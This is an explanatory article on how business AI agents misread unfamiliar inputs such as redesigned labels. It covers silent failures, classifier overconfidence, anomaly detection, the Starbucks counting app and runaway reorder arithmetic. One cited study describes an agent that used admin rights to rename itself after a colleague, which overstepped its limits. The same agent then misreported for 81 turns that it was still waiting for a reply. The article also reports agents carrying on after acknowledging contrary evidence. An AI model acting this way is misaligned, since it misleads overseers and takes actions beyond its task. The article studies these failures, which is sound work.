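# How business AI agents misread unfamiliar inputs and pursue unintended goals

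## What happens when a business agent takes something new for a fault

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions, such as placing orders or issuing refunds, without a person approving each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight". Companies use them to reorder stock, inspect packaging and settle customer complaints. Most of this work is routine, and the agent handles it with patterns or instructions suited to it. Problems start when the agent meets something that neither its training nor its instructions covered, such as a redesigned label or an odd request from a customer. It may mistake the new thing for a fault, follow an instruction to the letter where the person who wrote it assumed an exception, or work competently towards a goal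 that nobody intended.

### The holiday labels

In March 2026 the Korean news site DigitalToday, citing a CNBC report, described such a failure at a drinks manufacturer. When the company introduced new holiday labels, its AI system did not recognise them and kept ordering more production, which resulted in hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

DigitalToday gives the story a single sentence. It does not name the company or say what type of system was involved. A camera on the bottling line, a forecasting program and a language model with access to the ordering software would all fit. It also does not say how long the ordering went on, what the surplus cost or who noticed, and it cites no technical report. It attributes a neighbouring story, about a customer service agent that approved refunds against policy, to a named IBM executive, but names no source for the drinks story. The public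 therefore has only a second-hand account that it cannot trace to the factory.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, proposes 29 items for an incident report and makes seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the identity of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The drinks story offers a description, a rough link between system and outcome, and an economic harm that the reader can infer. It has no supporting material, no severity rating and nobody who vouches for it. Among the optional items, it lacks the date, the country, the system's name and version, its degree of autonomy and any steps for reproducing the failure. A news item does not have to meet that standard, but an engineer would need these details to say what went wrong.

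Even saying that the system treated the can as faulty is an inference. A system that fails to recognise a label might reject the can as a misprint or leave it out of the count. Either error could lead to extra production, but each would need a different fix. The case illustrates how a small, unfamiliar change can result in a large quantity of extra goods, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens and no evidence of the mechanism inside that particular system.

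### From a label to a production order

Four steps connect an unfamiliar input to a repeated action. Here they are with the label as the example, in a version that fits the published story but that nobody has confirmed:

1. An input arrives. A camera on the line captures a can in holiday colours.
2. The agent interprets it. The software has no category for the design and records a defective can, or no can.
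3. An objective selects an action. The recorded stock, meaning the quantity that the system believes it holds, sits below the target, so the system orders more production.
4. The result feeds the next decision. The new cans carry the same label, the software misreads them too, the apparent shortage persists, and the system orders again.

How fast the surplus grows depends on the size of each order and on how long it takes somebody to correct the count.

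Safety engineers have used a loop of this kind for years. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a controller, which may be a person or a program, that chooses actions using a "process model" of the current state of whatever it controls. Feedback from the process updates the model. Accidents can happen when the model does not match reality, either because it was wrong from the start or because the feedback is incorrect, missing or late. Leveson writes about chemical plants, but the scheme applies fairly easily to a warehouse. It also allows a limited use of the word "belief" for software, to mean a state that the program has stored and acts on, such as a stock figure, without implying an inner life.

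Unlike a classifier, an agent returns from the fourth step to the first. An inspector who misjudges one label makes one mistake, but in the version above, the agent's orders fill the line with more of the cans it misjudges. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failure modes, makes the general point that unfamiliar conditions are especially difficult for agents because their actions can change the environment and create feedback loops.

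### What the company wanted and what the system had

Saying that the drinks system "had the wrong goal" blurs the distinction between an objective, an intended goal and a proxy. The objective is what the designers trained or told the agent to achieve, as they wrote it down, such as keeping 50,000 sellable cans in the warehouse. The intended goal is what the business wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down, which in this case was enough cans for the holiday without a warehouse full of unsold ones in January. A proxy is something that matched the intended goal in training or in past data but can stop doing so. As long as the label stayed the same, the cans with the familiar label were the sellable cans, so software that counted familiar labels looked exactly like software that counted sellable cans.

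Developers train a model by showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it learns to recognise patterns in the examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in an agent's training and those it meets in use. A person would consider the holiday label a small shift, since the can and the drink stay the same, but its effect on the system depends on how much the system relied on the old label to make its judgement.

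Plenty of business software involves no training, though. A programmer may write a reorder rule by hand, and nobody outside the drinks company knows which parts of its system were learnt. Hand-written software also handles unfamiliar inputs badly. Leveson attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements, where the developers made incomplete or wrong assumptions about the system under control or left some of its possible states unhandled. A new label would be one of those unhandled states.

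### Five kinds of failure

Five kinds of failure can produce similar-looking damage. The examples are domestic on purpose, since none of the five depends on advanced technology.

| Kind of failure | What happens | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The agent forms a false belief about what an input means. | A cashier takes a newly issued banknote for a forgery. |
| Capability failure | The agent acts incompetently in a new situation and advances no goal. | A robot vacuum cleaner meets a deep rug and spins on the spot. |
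| Misspecification | The written objective or instruction itself rewards or permits something unwanted. | A call centre pays staff per finished call, and they hang up on the difficult callers. |
| Over-literal behaviour | The agent does what an instruction says where its author plainly meant something else or assumed an exception. | A house-sitter with orders to leave all post on the hall table leaves a box of frozen fish there for a week. |
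| Goal misgeneralisation | After training on a correct objective, the agent stays competent in a new situation and pursues a different goal there. | A dog earns treats for fetching its owner's slippers, always a red pair; the owner buys blue ones, and the dog expertly digs the red pair out of the bin. |

The dog differs from the other cases because its owner rewarded the right thing every time and gave no bad instruction, and its skills are intact. But "the owner's slippers" and "the red slippers" were the same pair throughout the training, so the treats reinforced both lessons equally. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early experimental paper on the problem, gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. The formal definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is based on capabilities and behaviour,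 and does not require the model to contain a representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

Sorting failures this way is useful in practice because the remedy for one can make another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans with two models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model would probably reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the second is systematically biased, improving the first could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more skilfully towards the wrong outcome. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, makes the more general point that stable performance under changed conditions is often necessary for safety but never enough to guarantee it.

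Misreading doesn't fit neatly into this contrast between skill and goals. An agent can have the right goal, plan well and still do damage because one stored fact is false. A misreading is the natural first guess at what went wrong with the drinks system, although a badly written reorder instruction could have produced the same pile of cans.

### Why the orders keep going through

Noe Ramos, vice president of AI operations at the software company Agiloft, told CNBC, according to DigitalToday, that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale, and that small errors can accumulate over time. This observation predates business agents. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) wrote that one might hope well-designed software would issue warnings when it meets unexpected inputs, but that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently.

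Part of the explanation is that a system can fail without any of its parts breaking first. Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a stop to replace its catalyst, and were warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, because scientists had once shown this in tests. But the catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, and gas built up. An automatic protection system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The operators took the alarms and pressure swings for normal start-up behaviour and added heat. Every protective device worked as designed until the pressure burst the reactor. The operators made the opposite mistake to an agent that takes a harmless new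 input for a fault, but an untested change had made an old assumption false, much as a new label might.

In an ordering system, a valid order is the counterpart of a working valve. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of how to check agents' actions before they take effect, sorts actions into three classes. An action can succeed, fail cleanly (the system refuses it and the agent can recover), or fail silently (it takes effect on the wrong target without raising a signal). Error handling that waits for an error message never starts when the failure is silent. A production order based on a false stock figure is slightly different, because it reaches the right factory for the wrong reason. It would still pass the same checks, since the product code exists, the quantity is plausible and the factory has capacity.

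Monitoring the overall outcome is of limited help. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents on long decision-making tasks, finds that the first error tends to come early in a run and that accuracy at later steps does not recover. A monitor that checks only whether the whole task succeeded will miss this decline until the task has failed, because no intermediate step looks anomalous in isolation. Overproduction is even harder to detect this way, because managers who watch for empty shelves will not find any.

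*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company was assigned to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The chat software permitted each of these actions, and it is sensible for an employee to wait for an answer after asking a question.

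Wang and colleagues then examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems built on language models. In 72 per cent of them, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. Mostly the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one of them acknowledged it and carried on. Misread or dropped observations started only 11 per cent of the failures, but these failures took a median of 8.5 steps to show, against 5 for those that began with a fabricated fact. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response fully removed the false state. Typically the agent changed its next action and kept the belief behind it. These figures need some caution because a language model, Claude, did the annotation with no human check on agreement, and because the tasks were question answering and programming in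 sandboxes, where no run altered an outside system in the way a factory order does.

There is less evidence from live systems. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 53 per cent of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning they came to light only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample draws on court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, so it over-represents failures large enough to reach a court or a regulator. Bajaj also counts the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, in use from 1999, as an AI failure, which is a loose use of the term. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a single personal-assistant system in continuous use, which had 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks. The tests, health checks and governance audits all kept passing during most incidents, and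 people looking at the system's output caught roughly 70 per cent of the silent failures.

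## Why recognition systems class unfamiliar labels and products as errors

An agent that acts on photographs or payments needs software to identify what they show. Often this is a classifier, a program that sorts every input into one of several classes. In the classic design, described in *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), developers train the model on a fixed set of classes, called a closed set, and anything outside it counts as unfamiliar. The classifier on a bottling line may have just two classes, "good product" and "fault", and a fraud filter may have "genuine" and "fraudulent". When a bottle with a holiday label comes down the line, the classifier still has to choose one of its two classes because it has no class for "new".

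### Choosing from a fixed list

A closed-set classifier works in four steps:

1. The input goes in as numbers. A photograph becomes a grid of brightness values, and a payment becomes a row with the amount, the time, the shop and so on.
2. The model turns these numbers into one score for each class. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and a high one means that the input has features that went with that class in training.
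3. A formula called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which the software treats as probabilities.
4. The class with the highest probability wins.

For an input $x$ and $K$ classes with scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, softmax gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}.$$

Suppose the inspector on the bottling line gives a new label a score of 0.5 for "good product" and 2.5 for "fault". Since $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65 and $e^{2.5}$ is about 12.18, the probability of "fault" is 12.18 divided by their sum, 13.83, or 88 per cent. "Good product" gets 12 per cent. Yet the model has learned nothing about this label. Its scores come from whatever features helped to separate good cans from bad ones in the old photographs. If the bad ones mostly had stains or torn print, the model may give a higher "fault" score to any can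 with irregular patches of red, and a holiday design can have many of them.

With two classes, the result depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of −9.5 and −7.5 also produce 88 per cent. Softmax discards how low both scores are, which might have indicated that the can resembles neither class. The higher-scoring class also gets at least 50 per cent whatever the input, so the probabilities cannot represent "neither".

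A recognition system can return "none of these" only if someone builds in that option, and the obvious ways of doing so have problems. A third class for unknown things needs training examples of things that nobody has seen yet. A rule that sends every case below 90 per cent probability to a person would catch the label in the example, where the gap between the scores is 2. But if the gap were 3, the probability would be 95 per cent and the can would go straight to the reject bin.

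Developers can also use a prompt to limit a general-purpose language model to a fixed set of answers. In one test in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the prompt lists 1,000 classes and instructs the model to output only one. A company that asks a model to inspect a can and reply only "OK" or "DEFECT" has also built a closed-set classifier, even if the same model could have described the snowflakes on the label.

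### Why confidence stays high on strange inputs

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a large family of neural networks, the winning label's probability rises as inputs look less like the training data, instead of falling towards an even split between labels.

These networks consist largely of ReLUs, simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two states, every class score is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with straight edges. Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a growing factor eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, the leading class's lead over the others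 grows in proportion to the factor. If the label in the example already lay in such a region, and leaving the constants aside, doubling its numbers would raise the lead from 2 to 4 and the probability from 88 to 98 per cent. Multiplying the original numbers by five would raise the lead to 10 and the probability to above 99.99 per cent. Hein and colleagues show that the probability approaches 100 per cent in almost every direction, and note that rejecting low-confidence answers cannot catch these inputs.

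The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, though. Pixels run only from black to white, so it does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, and a holiday label is not "far away" in this sense. Their measurements matter more than the proof for an inspection camera. They trained networks on one collection of images and then showed them others. The table gives the average probability of the winning class after ordinary training and after a modified training that also pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on images of random noise.

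| The network learned | It then saw | Ordinary training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | New handwritten digits | 99% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82% | 75% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 65% | 24% |
| Animals and vehicles | New pictures of the same kinds | 95% | 95% |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 80% | 26% |

The digit network could answer only with one of the ten digits, yet when shown letters it still assigned its choice an average probability of 82 per cent. The modified training helps a great deal with clothing and house numbers but hardly at all with letters, which look much more like digits. A familiar can with a redesigned label is probably closer to the letters than to the clothing, so this training may help least in the case that matters most to a factory.

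These networks are small by current standards, but *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still finds a long tail of overconfident predictions when standard classifiers receive clearly unfamiliar images.

### Newer models and "none of the above"

Vision-language models learn from large collections of images with accompanying text, and can compare a picture with any description, including one that no developer put on a list of labels. They can recognise more than closed-set systems can, but they still have limits.

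Luo and colleagues tested 37 such models on 560 concepts, including recent things, culturally specific ones and objects whose printed text conflicts with their appearance. They counted a concept as recognised when the model's similarity score for the image and its description exceeded a threshold, set separately for each model so that only about 5 per cent of ordinary background images would exceed it for any of the concepts. On the harder part of the test, the best model recognised 59.6 per cent and the worst 0.5 per cent. Models from 2025 averaged 52.4 per cent, barely more than the 51.4 per cent for models from 2024. This part is difficult partly because it consists of images that one older model, CLIP, had matched poorly with their descriptions. Many of the images came from web searches, so selecting them this way may also have picked up some with wrong descriptions. The test doesn't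 measure how confident a model is when it fails to recognise something.

The evidence on how well these models judge their own confidence is mixed. *OODBench* (2026) reports that the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP2 could be highly confident that an image did not match a category when it did. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes CLIP as well calibrated before tuning, meaning that its probabilities roughly match how often it is right. Once tuned for a particular set of classes, it is underconfident about those classes and overconfident about new ones. Both findings can be true because a model can be well calibrated on average and still confidently wrong about hard images. The second finding is a problem for businesses, because tuning a general model to the company's own products is an obvious way to improve it.

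Models often choose a wrong label even when they are allowed to reject all the labels on offer. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 22,831 multiple-choice questions about photographs. The fifth option was always "None of the above", which was correct about 15 per cent of the time. Gemini-3-Flash had the best overall score, at 77 per cent, but chose "None of the above" in only 52 per cent of the questions where that was correct. GPT-5 did so in 38 per cent. Qwen3-VL-235B was the best at finding the correct answer when the list contained one (83 per cent), but it spotted only 35 per cent of the lists that did not. Skill at recognising things therefore does not bring the ability to notice that the right answer is missing. Cambrian, a weaker open-source model, spotted 65 per cent of the lists with no correct answer,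 but it also wrongly chose "None of the above" in 29 per cent of the other questions.

Tong and colleagues then replaced the photographs with random noise, which supports no answer. The 20 open-source models still chose a concrete answer almost half the time. Instructing them to be cautious made them choose "None of the above" more often, both rightly and wrongly, but they got no better at telling when it applied. Five human volunteers were worse than the strongest models at recognising what was in the pictures but better at rejecting lists that lacked the correct answer (67.5 per cent against 52.5 per cent for the best model). Each volunteer saw only eight such lists, so the size of that gap is uncertain. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) similarly found that some models rarely answered "Unknown" when given that option on yes-or-no questions about degraded images.

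All of these tests use general images rather than cans on a production line, but they suggest that a company is unlikely to solve the problem just by buying a newer model and adding a "not sure" option.

### Detectors that treat the unusual as suspect

Overconfidence in classifiers is avoidable. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network whose scores depend on the distance between the input and stored training examples approaches equal probabilities for all classes as that distance grows. Anomaly detectors, which many factories use for inspection, measure a similar distance but treat a large one as a fault.

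This is a sensible design for most of the year. Defects are rare and take many forms, while photographs of good products are plentiful, so developers train the detector on good products alone and have it flag whatever deviates from them. *SPARC* (2026) distinguishes three main ways of doing this. Some detectors try to reconstruct the image and measure what they get wrong, some estimate how probable each part of it is, and some compare it with a stored memory of normal features. The third is the easiest to follow, in simplified form:

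1. During training, the software cuts photographs of good cans into small patches. A neural network turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and the software stores these lists.
2. For every new can, it produces the same kind of list for each patch and finds the closest one in its memory.
3. The largest of these distances becomes the can's anomaly score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the can.

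In symbols, the score of an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \max_{p \in x} \; \min_{m \in M} \; \lVert \phi(p) - m \rVert,$$

where $p$ runs over the patches, $\phi(p)$ is the list of numbers for a patch and $M$ is the memory.

Suppose good cans score up to 2 and the engineers set the threshold at 3. A hairline scratch might score 4. A printed snowflake, in a spot where every stored can is plain blue, might score 7 and so look worse than the scratch. The score measures how far a patch is from its nearest match in the memory, not whether a designer or a damaged roller made the mark. A person can tell the two apart by knowing that it's December, that snowflakes are a common decoration and that the same one appears on every can, but the formula includes none of this information.

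*NFAD* (2026) describes how much smaller changes, such as different lighting, backgrounds or camera settings, can also move pictures of normal products away from the learned pattern and make them look anomalous. It proposes a correction that filters out such global variation while keeping the signs of real defects. This filter may be less useful for a new snowflake design than for a change in lighting, because the design changes particular parts of the can, as many defects do, while lighting affects the whole picture.

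*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) argues that what counts as normal on a real production line usually changes gradually, as tools wear, seasons alter the light and new batches of material arrive. Researchers have tended to test detectors on abrupt switches between kinds of product, such as from bottles to cables. A holiday label falls between these cases, because the product stays the same but its appearance changes abruptly.

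The label also differs from ordinary drift because somebody chose it. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics* (2026) deals with changes of specification, which can turn an anomaly into a normal product or the reverse. At the drinks company, the snowflake becomes correct in November, and in January a can that still carries it may be a mistake. The image is the same on both dates, so a system can't tell whether the can is correct without information from the people who chose the design.

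Normal patterns of payments and sales changed within weeks in the spring of 2020, as households under lockdown stocked up on toilet paper and shopped more online. A fraud detector trained only on purchases from 2019 would have scored a customer's first online grocery order, at three times the usual size, as very different from anything in that customer's history. Its training data included no purchases from the lockdown, when such behavior had become normal.

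### What a change of packaging does to the error rate

It would be useful to compare how many good products an inspection system rejects before and after a packaging change, but published figures are hard to find. Manufacturers must have them, since they have to deal with the rejected products, but they have little reason to publish them.

In the closest research, *Prototype-Guided Dynamic Domain Modulation and a Large-Scale Multi-SKU Benchmark*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,119 production-line images of shampoo bottles in 48 variants, with seven kinds of defect. Label layout, bottle shape and surface reflection can all substantially change how the same scratch looks, so they test the system on variants left out of its training. A random split of the images is easier to arrange, but it can put almost identical bottles in both the training and test sets, and then it measures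 only how well the system handles products it was trained on. A company buying inspection software could usefully ask whether the advertised accuracy was measured on new variants, because a figure from a random split gives very little indication of how the system will handle next year's label.

Even a modest rise in false alarms matters because real faults are so rare. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a Bosch production dataset of almost 1.2 million parts with an anomaly rate of 0.6 per cent. At that rate, about six in every 1,000 parts are bad. A detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good parts raises about 50 false alarms, and one that mistakes a new design for a defect could flag all 994. The same paper lists the consequences of false alarms as wasted product, downtime and "alarm fatigue", the loss of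 trust that occurs when most warnings are false. People who no longer trust the warnings are more likely to miss the next real defect.

Shops face the problem more often than factories do, since they stock thousands of products from companies that can redesign their packaging at any time. According to *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026), new products and redesigns appear daily, which makes fixed classifiers unsustainable for groceries. It instead ranks the entries in a product catalogue by how well their text matches the photograph. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (2026) does something similar with catalogue pictures. Staff can then add a product by adding a catalogue entry, without retraining the model, but this helps only if they add the entry before the product arrives. A ranking also always has a top result, so without a minimum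 standard for a match, the system will identify a carton that isn't in the catalogue as the most similar product that is.

### Starbucks' automated counting

In September 2025 Starbucks announced the rapid rollout of a counting app for its North American cafes. Workers held a tablet up to the shelves of milk and syrup, and the app identified and counted the items using a camera and LIDAR, a laser-based distance sensor. Restaurant Technology News' *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug* (2026) lists what the app's maker, NomadGo, claimed at launch: more than 11,000 locations, counts up to eight times faster than by hand, and 99 per cent accuracy. If 99 per cent accuracy means one wrong entry in every 100, and each store counts 100 items, one round of counting would leave about 11,000 wrong entries across the chain.

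*Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*, a January 2026 Reuters investigation by Cunningham, draws on accounts from ten cafe workers and managers who used the app and said it frequently miscounted, confused similar types of milk or missed items altogether. In a video that Starbucks itself uploaded, the app counts the bottles on either side of a peppermint syrup but skips the syrup. Starbucks replied that the app had improved product availability but did not say by how much.

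By late May 2026, Starbucks had withdrawn the tool. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington State, told Fortune that it "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*. This decline would be expected if products and packaging changed and the app did not keep up, but also if shelves got messier or staff scanned them less carefully. Neither Starbucks nor NomadGo has given a technical cause. Cunningham's report offers some support for the packaging explanation. Former employees told Reuters that Starbucks could not count stock in its stores with cameras, as other American food chains do, because its packaging was not standardized, with 1,500 pairings of cups and lids from different vendors. However, they were describing the chain's supplies in general, not explaining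 why this app confused two kinds of milk.

Addison said the wrong counts affected what the company shipped to stores, so cafes did not get enough of what they were running out of. According to Rogelberg, this happened whether the app overcounted or undercounted, which is odd because an undercount would normally lead to a larger delivery.

But neither Reuters nor Fortune reported any runaway ordering. Reuters did find that stores across the United States received too much seasonal food in September 2025, and a barista in Connecticut threw away three rubbish bags of it in one night. Cunningham links this to a separate decision to scale back an older automated ordering program shortly before the autumn promotion. Starbucks said afterwards that it had returned control of inventory to its cafe teams. Those teams also had an advantage that a production line may lack, because the person holding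 the tablet was standing in front of the shelf and could see the bottle the app had missed.

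## How one wrong stock record produces order after order

When a counting app misses a bottle, the stock record is wrong. The harm depends on the rule that turns the record into an order. One standard rule, simple enough to work through by hand, can fill a warehouse with surplus cans even when the arithmetic is correct.

### The order-up-to rule

The company sets a target level, $S$, and reviews its stock at regular intervals. At each review it orders enough to get back to the target, after allowing for goods that are already on their way:

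$$\text{order} = S - (\text{recorded stock} + \text{outstanding orders}).$$

*Service Levels and Lead Times in Supply Chains*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, applies the rule to a Medtronic distribution centre for pacemakers. The centre ships about 81 units a week and waits three weeks for each delivery. With a target of 625, it averages about 302 units on the shelf and 242 on order. If the rule ignored outstanding orders, the centre would order the same units again every week until the first delivery arrived.

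Once stock has reached the target, each order replaces what customers have bought since the last review. *Inventory Basics* (Willems, 2001), a teaching note, calls this a "pull" system because sales pull new goods in. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) lists four conditions under which a constant target is the best policy: the company has no reason to forecast from past demand, the supplier never runs out and always takes the same time to deliver, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price stays the same. Orders then vary exactly as much as sales do. The rule also corrects overstocking, because a company with more stock than its target orders nothing until customers have bought the excess.

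But this correction depends on the stock record. Willems's note assumes a reliable supply and calculates stock as the starting quantity, minus sales, plus deliveries received. If deliveries are missing from that calculation, the stock figure can only fall.

### Five days of holiday cans

The following example uses invented numbers and is not a reconstruction of any company's system, including that of the drinks manufacturer in DigitalToday's report.

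A company aims to keep 100,000 cans in stock and starts with that many, all with the old label. Customers buy 20,000 a day, and the warehouse ships the oldest cans first. The ordering system checks the stock every evening, and its orders arrive the next day. All the new cans carry a holiday label that the counting software does not recognise, so it adds none of them to the recorded stock. The ordering system still marks each order as delivered, which removes it from the outstanding orders.

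| Day | Recorded stock in the evening | New order | Cans actually in the warehouse | Surplus so far (total ordered minus total sold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 140,000 | 120,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The first order is correct. On the second evening, the 20,000 cans from that order are in the warehouse, but the record doesn't include them, so the system orders them again along with the second day's sales. With accurate records, it would have ordered 20,000 cans every evening, or 100,000 over the five days. Instead it orders 300,000, which leaves a surplus of 200,000. On the fifth evening, the warehouse contains 200,000 cans and another 100,000 are on their way, but the record shows none.

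In this example, the orders keep growing only because one part of the software treats the cans as received while another does not. This could happen if a production line reports a finished run to the ordering system while a camera reports that the run produced no sellable cans. If each order had stayed open until the software counted the cans in, outstanding orders would have grown by 20,000 a day, exactly offsetting the fall in recorded stock. The system would have kept ordering 20,000 a day, and the company would have had a growing list of apparently overdue deliveries but no surplus.

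### Why the surplus grows with the square of the delay

Let $d$ be daily sales. After $k$ days the record is short by all the sales so far, so that evening's order is $kd$. The orders over $n$ days add up to

$$d(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{d\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Customers bought only $dn$ cans in that time, so the surplus is

$$\frac{d\,n(n+1)}{2} - dn = \frac{d\,n(n-1)}{2}.$$

In the example, the system orders replacements for the first day's sales five times, for the second day's four times, and so on. Each day that nobody notices the error adds another repeat order for every earlier day, so the surplus grows roughly with the square of the delay. The surplus is 60,000 cans if someone spots the error after the third order, and more than three times that if they spot it two days later.

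The formula holds only while the recorded stock lasts, which is $S/d$ days, or five here. After that, the warehouse has run out of old cans and ships new ones. The software never added the new cans to its record, so it presumably doesn't subtract them when they are sold. The record stays at zero, the system orders the full 100,000 every evening, and the surplus grows by 80,000 a day. If the software did subtract those sales and let the record go negative, the orders would keep getting larger.

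Slower delivery makes the error grow more slowly, because the system still counts an order in transit. If delivery took two days, the five orders would be 20,000, 20,000, 40,000, 40,000 and 60,000, and the surplus would be 80,000 instead of 200,000. Less frequent reviews also help. With next-day delivery, four days of daily reviews produce a surplus of 120,000, while reviews every other day produce only 40,000. Companies generally want frequent reviews and quick deliveries because both let them hold less stock, but here both give the system more chances to repeat its mistake.

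### Why no single order looks wrong

A planner who checks the third order sees a request for 60,000 cans, a recorded stock of 40,000, no outstanding orders and a target of 100,000. Those figures call for an order of exactly that size. It is three times the usual size, but a drinks company might expect that before a holiday, and none of the five orders exceeds the target. The recorded stock is also consistent with sales, because 100,000 cans minus three days' sales leaves 40,000.

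Comparing the number of cans the factory produced with the number the warehouse recorded as received is a better way to detect the error than comparing orders with sales. By the second evening, the factory has produced 20,000 cans and the warehouse has recorded none. By the fifth, the factory has produced 200,000 and the warehouse record is still zero. Breakages or a late lorry might explain some missing cans, but not the absence of every delivery. The system is also ordering twice as many cans as customers buy by the second evening, but this is only a hint, because a company deliberately building up stock would show the same pattern.

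The two figures have to come from different sources, though. If the production total comes from the same camera that fails to recognise the label, it will also be zero and the comparison will show no discrepancy. A machine that counts filled cans regardless of label, or the weight of the loaded pallets, would provide an independent figure.

*Inventory Systems with Record Inaccuracy* (Chehrazi, 2025) models physical stock and recorded stock as separate quantities, whereas standard stock control often treats them as the same. Sales change both, unseen losses change only the physical stock, and transaction errors change only the record. In the five-day example, sales lower both quantities but deliveries raise only one.

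### How often stock records are wrong

Retailers had inaccurate stock records long before they had AI agents. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65 per cent were wrong. The errors averaged five units per product, about 35 per cent of the average quantity on the shelf. *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2004) reports that at a global retailer, only 51 per cent of an average store's records matched the shelves exactly, while 76 per cent were within five units. Both retailers used these records to reorder stock automatically.

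More recent figures are similar. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, studied 11 British shops of a large supermarket chain, with about 24,000 products and 150,000 stock-count records. They found that 35.3 per cent of the records were accurate, 39.4 per cent showed more stock than the shop had, and 25.3 per cent showed less.

An automatic system orders late or not at all when the stock record is too high, and orders goods the shop does not need when the record is too low. If the shelf is empty, a record that is too high can stay frozen, because there are no sales to lower it and it does not trigger an order. Rekik and colleagues also arranged a full stock count in a field experiment with two city-centre shops. Sales rose by about 11 per cent over the following two months, and the whole increase came from products whose records had been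 too high. The experiment measured sales rather than the cost of surplus stock, so it provides little evidence about the cost of the error in the five-day example.

These studies show that wrong stock records are common, but they do not show that runaway orders are common. Most of the errors were small. In the supermarket study, 90 per cent of the differences were within ten units, and records that were too low were off by an average of 6.6 units. A fixed error of that size leads to one unnecessary order of about six units. Ordering then returns to normal, and the shop carries the extra units until somebody counts the shelf. The same would be true of the holiday cans if the software missed one delivery and recognised the next. Orders keep growing only if the error grows with every delivery, and these studies do not show how often that happens because they measured only how many records were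 wrong on the day of a count.

Some known causes of stock record errors could repeat. Kang and Gershwin mention receiving clerks who overlook a difference between a shipment and its paperwork, which may happen only once. They also mention wrong labels, which make a scanner change the record of a different product and can do so for every item that carries them. Rekik and colleagues found larger errors in products that shops restocked more often, which fits the idea that each delivery is another chance for a recording error.

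However, they found smaller errors in products that spent more days on promotion. They suggest that staff may check promoted goods more carefully, partly because suppliers reimburse shops for promotions and want reliable sales figures. A holiday edition in a supermarket might therefore get more attention than an ordinary can. A factory that relies on a camera may have no such checks.

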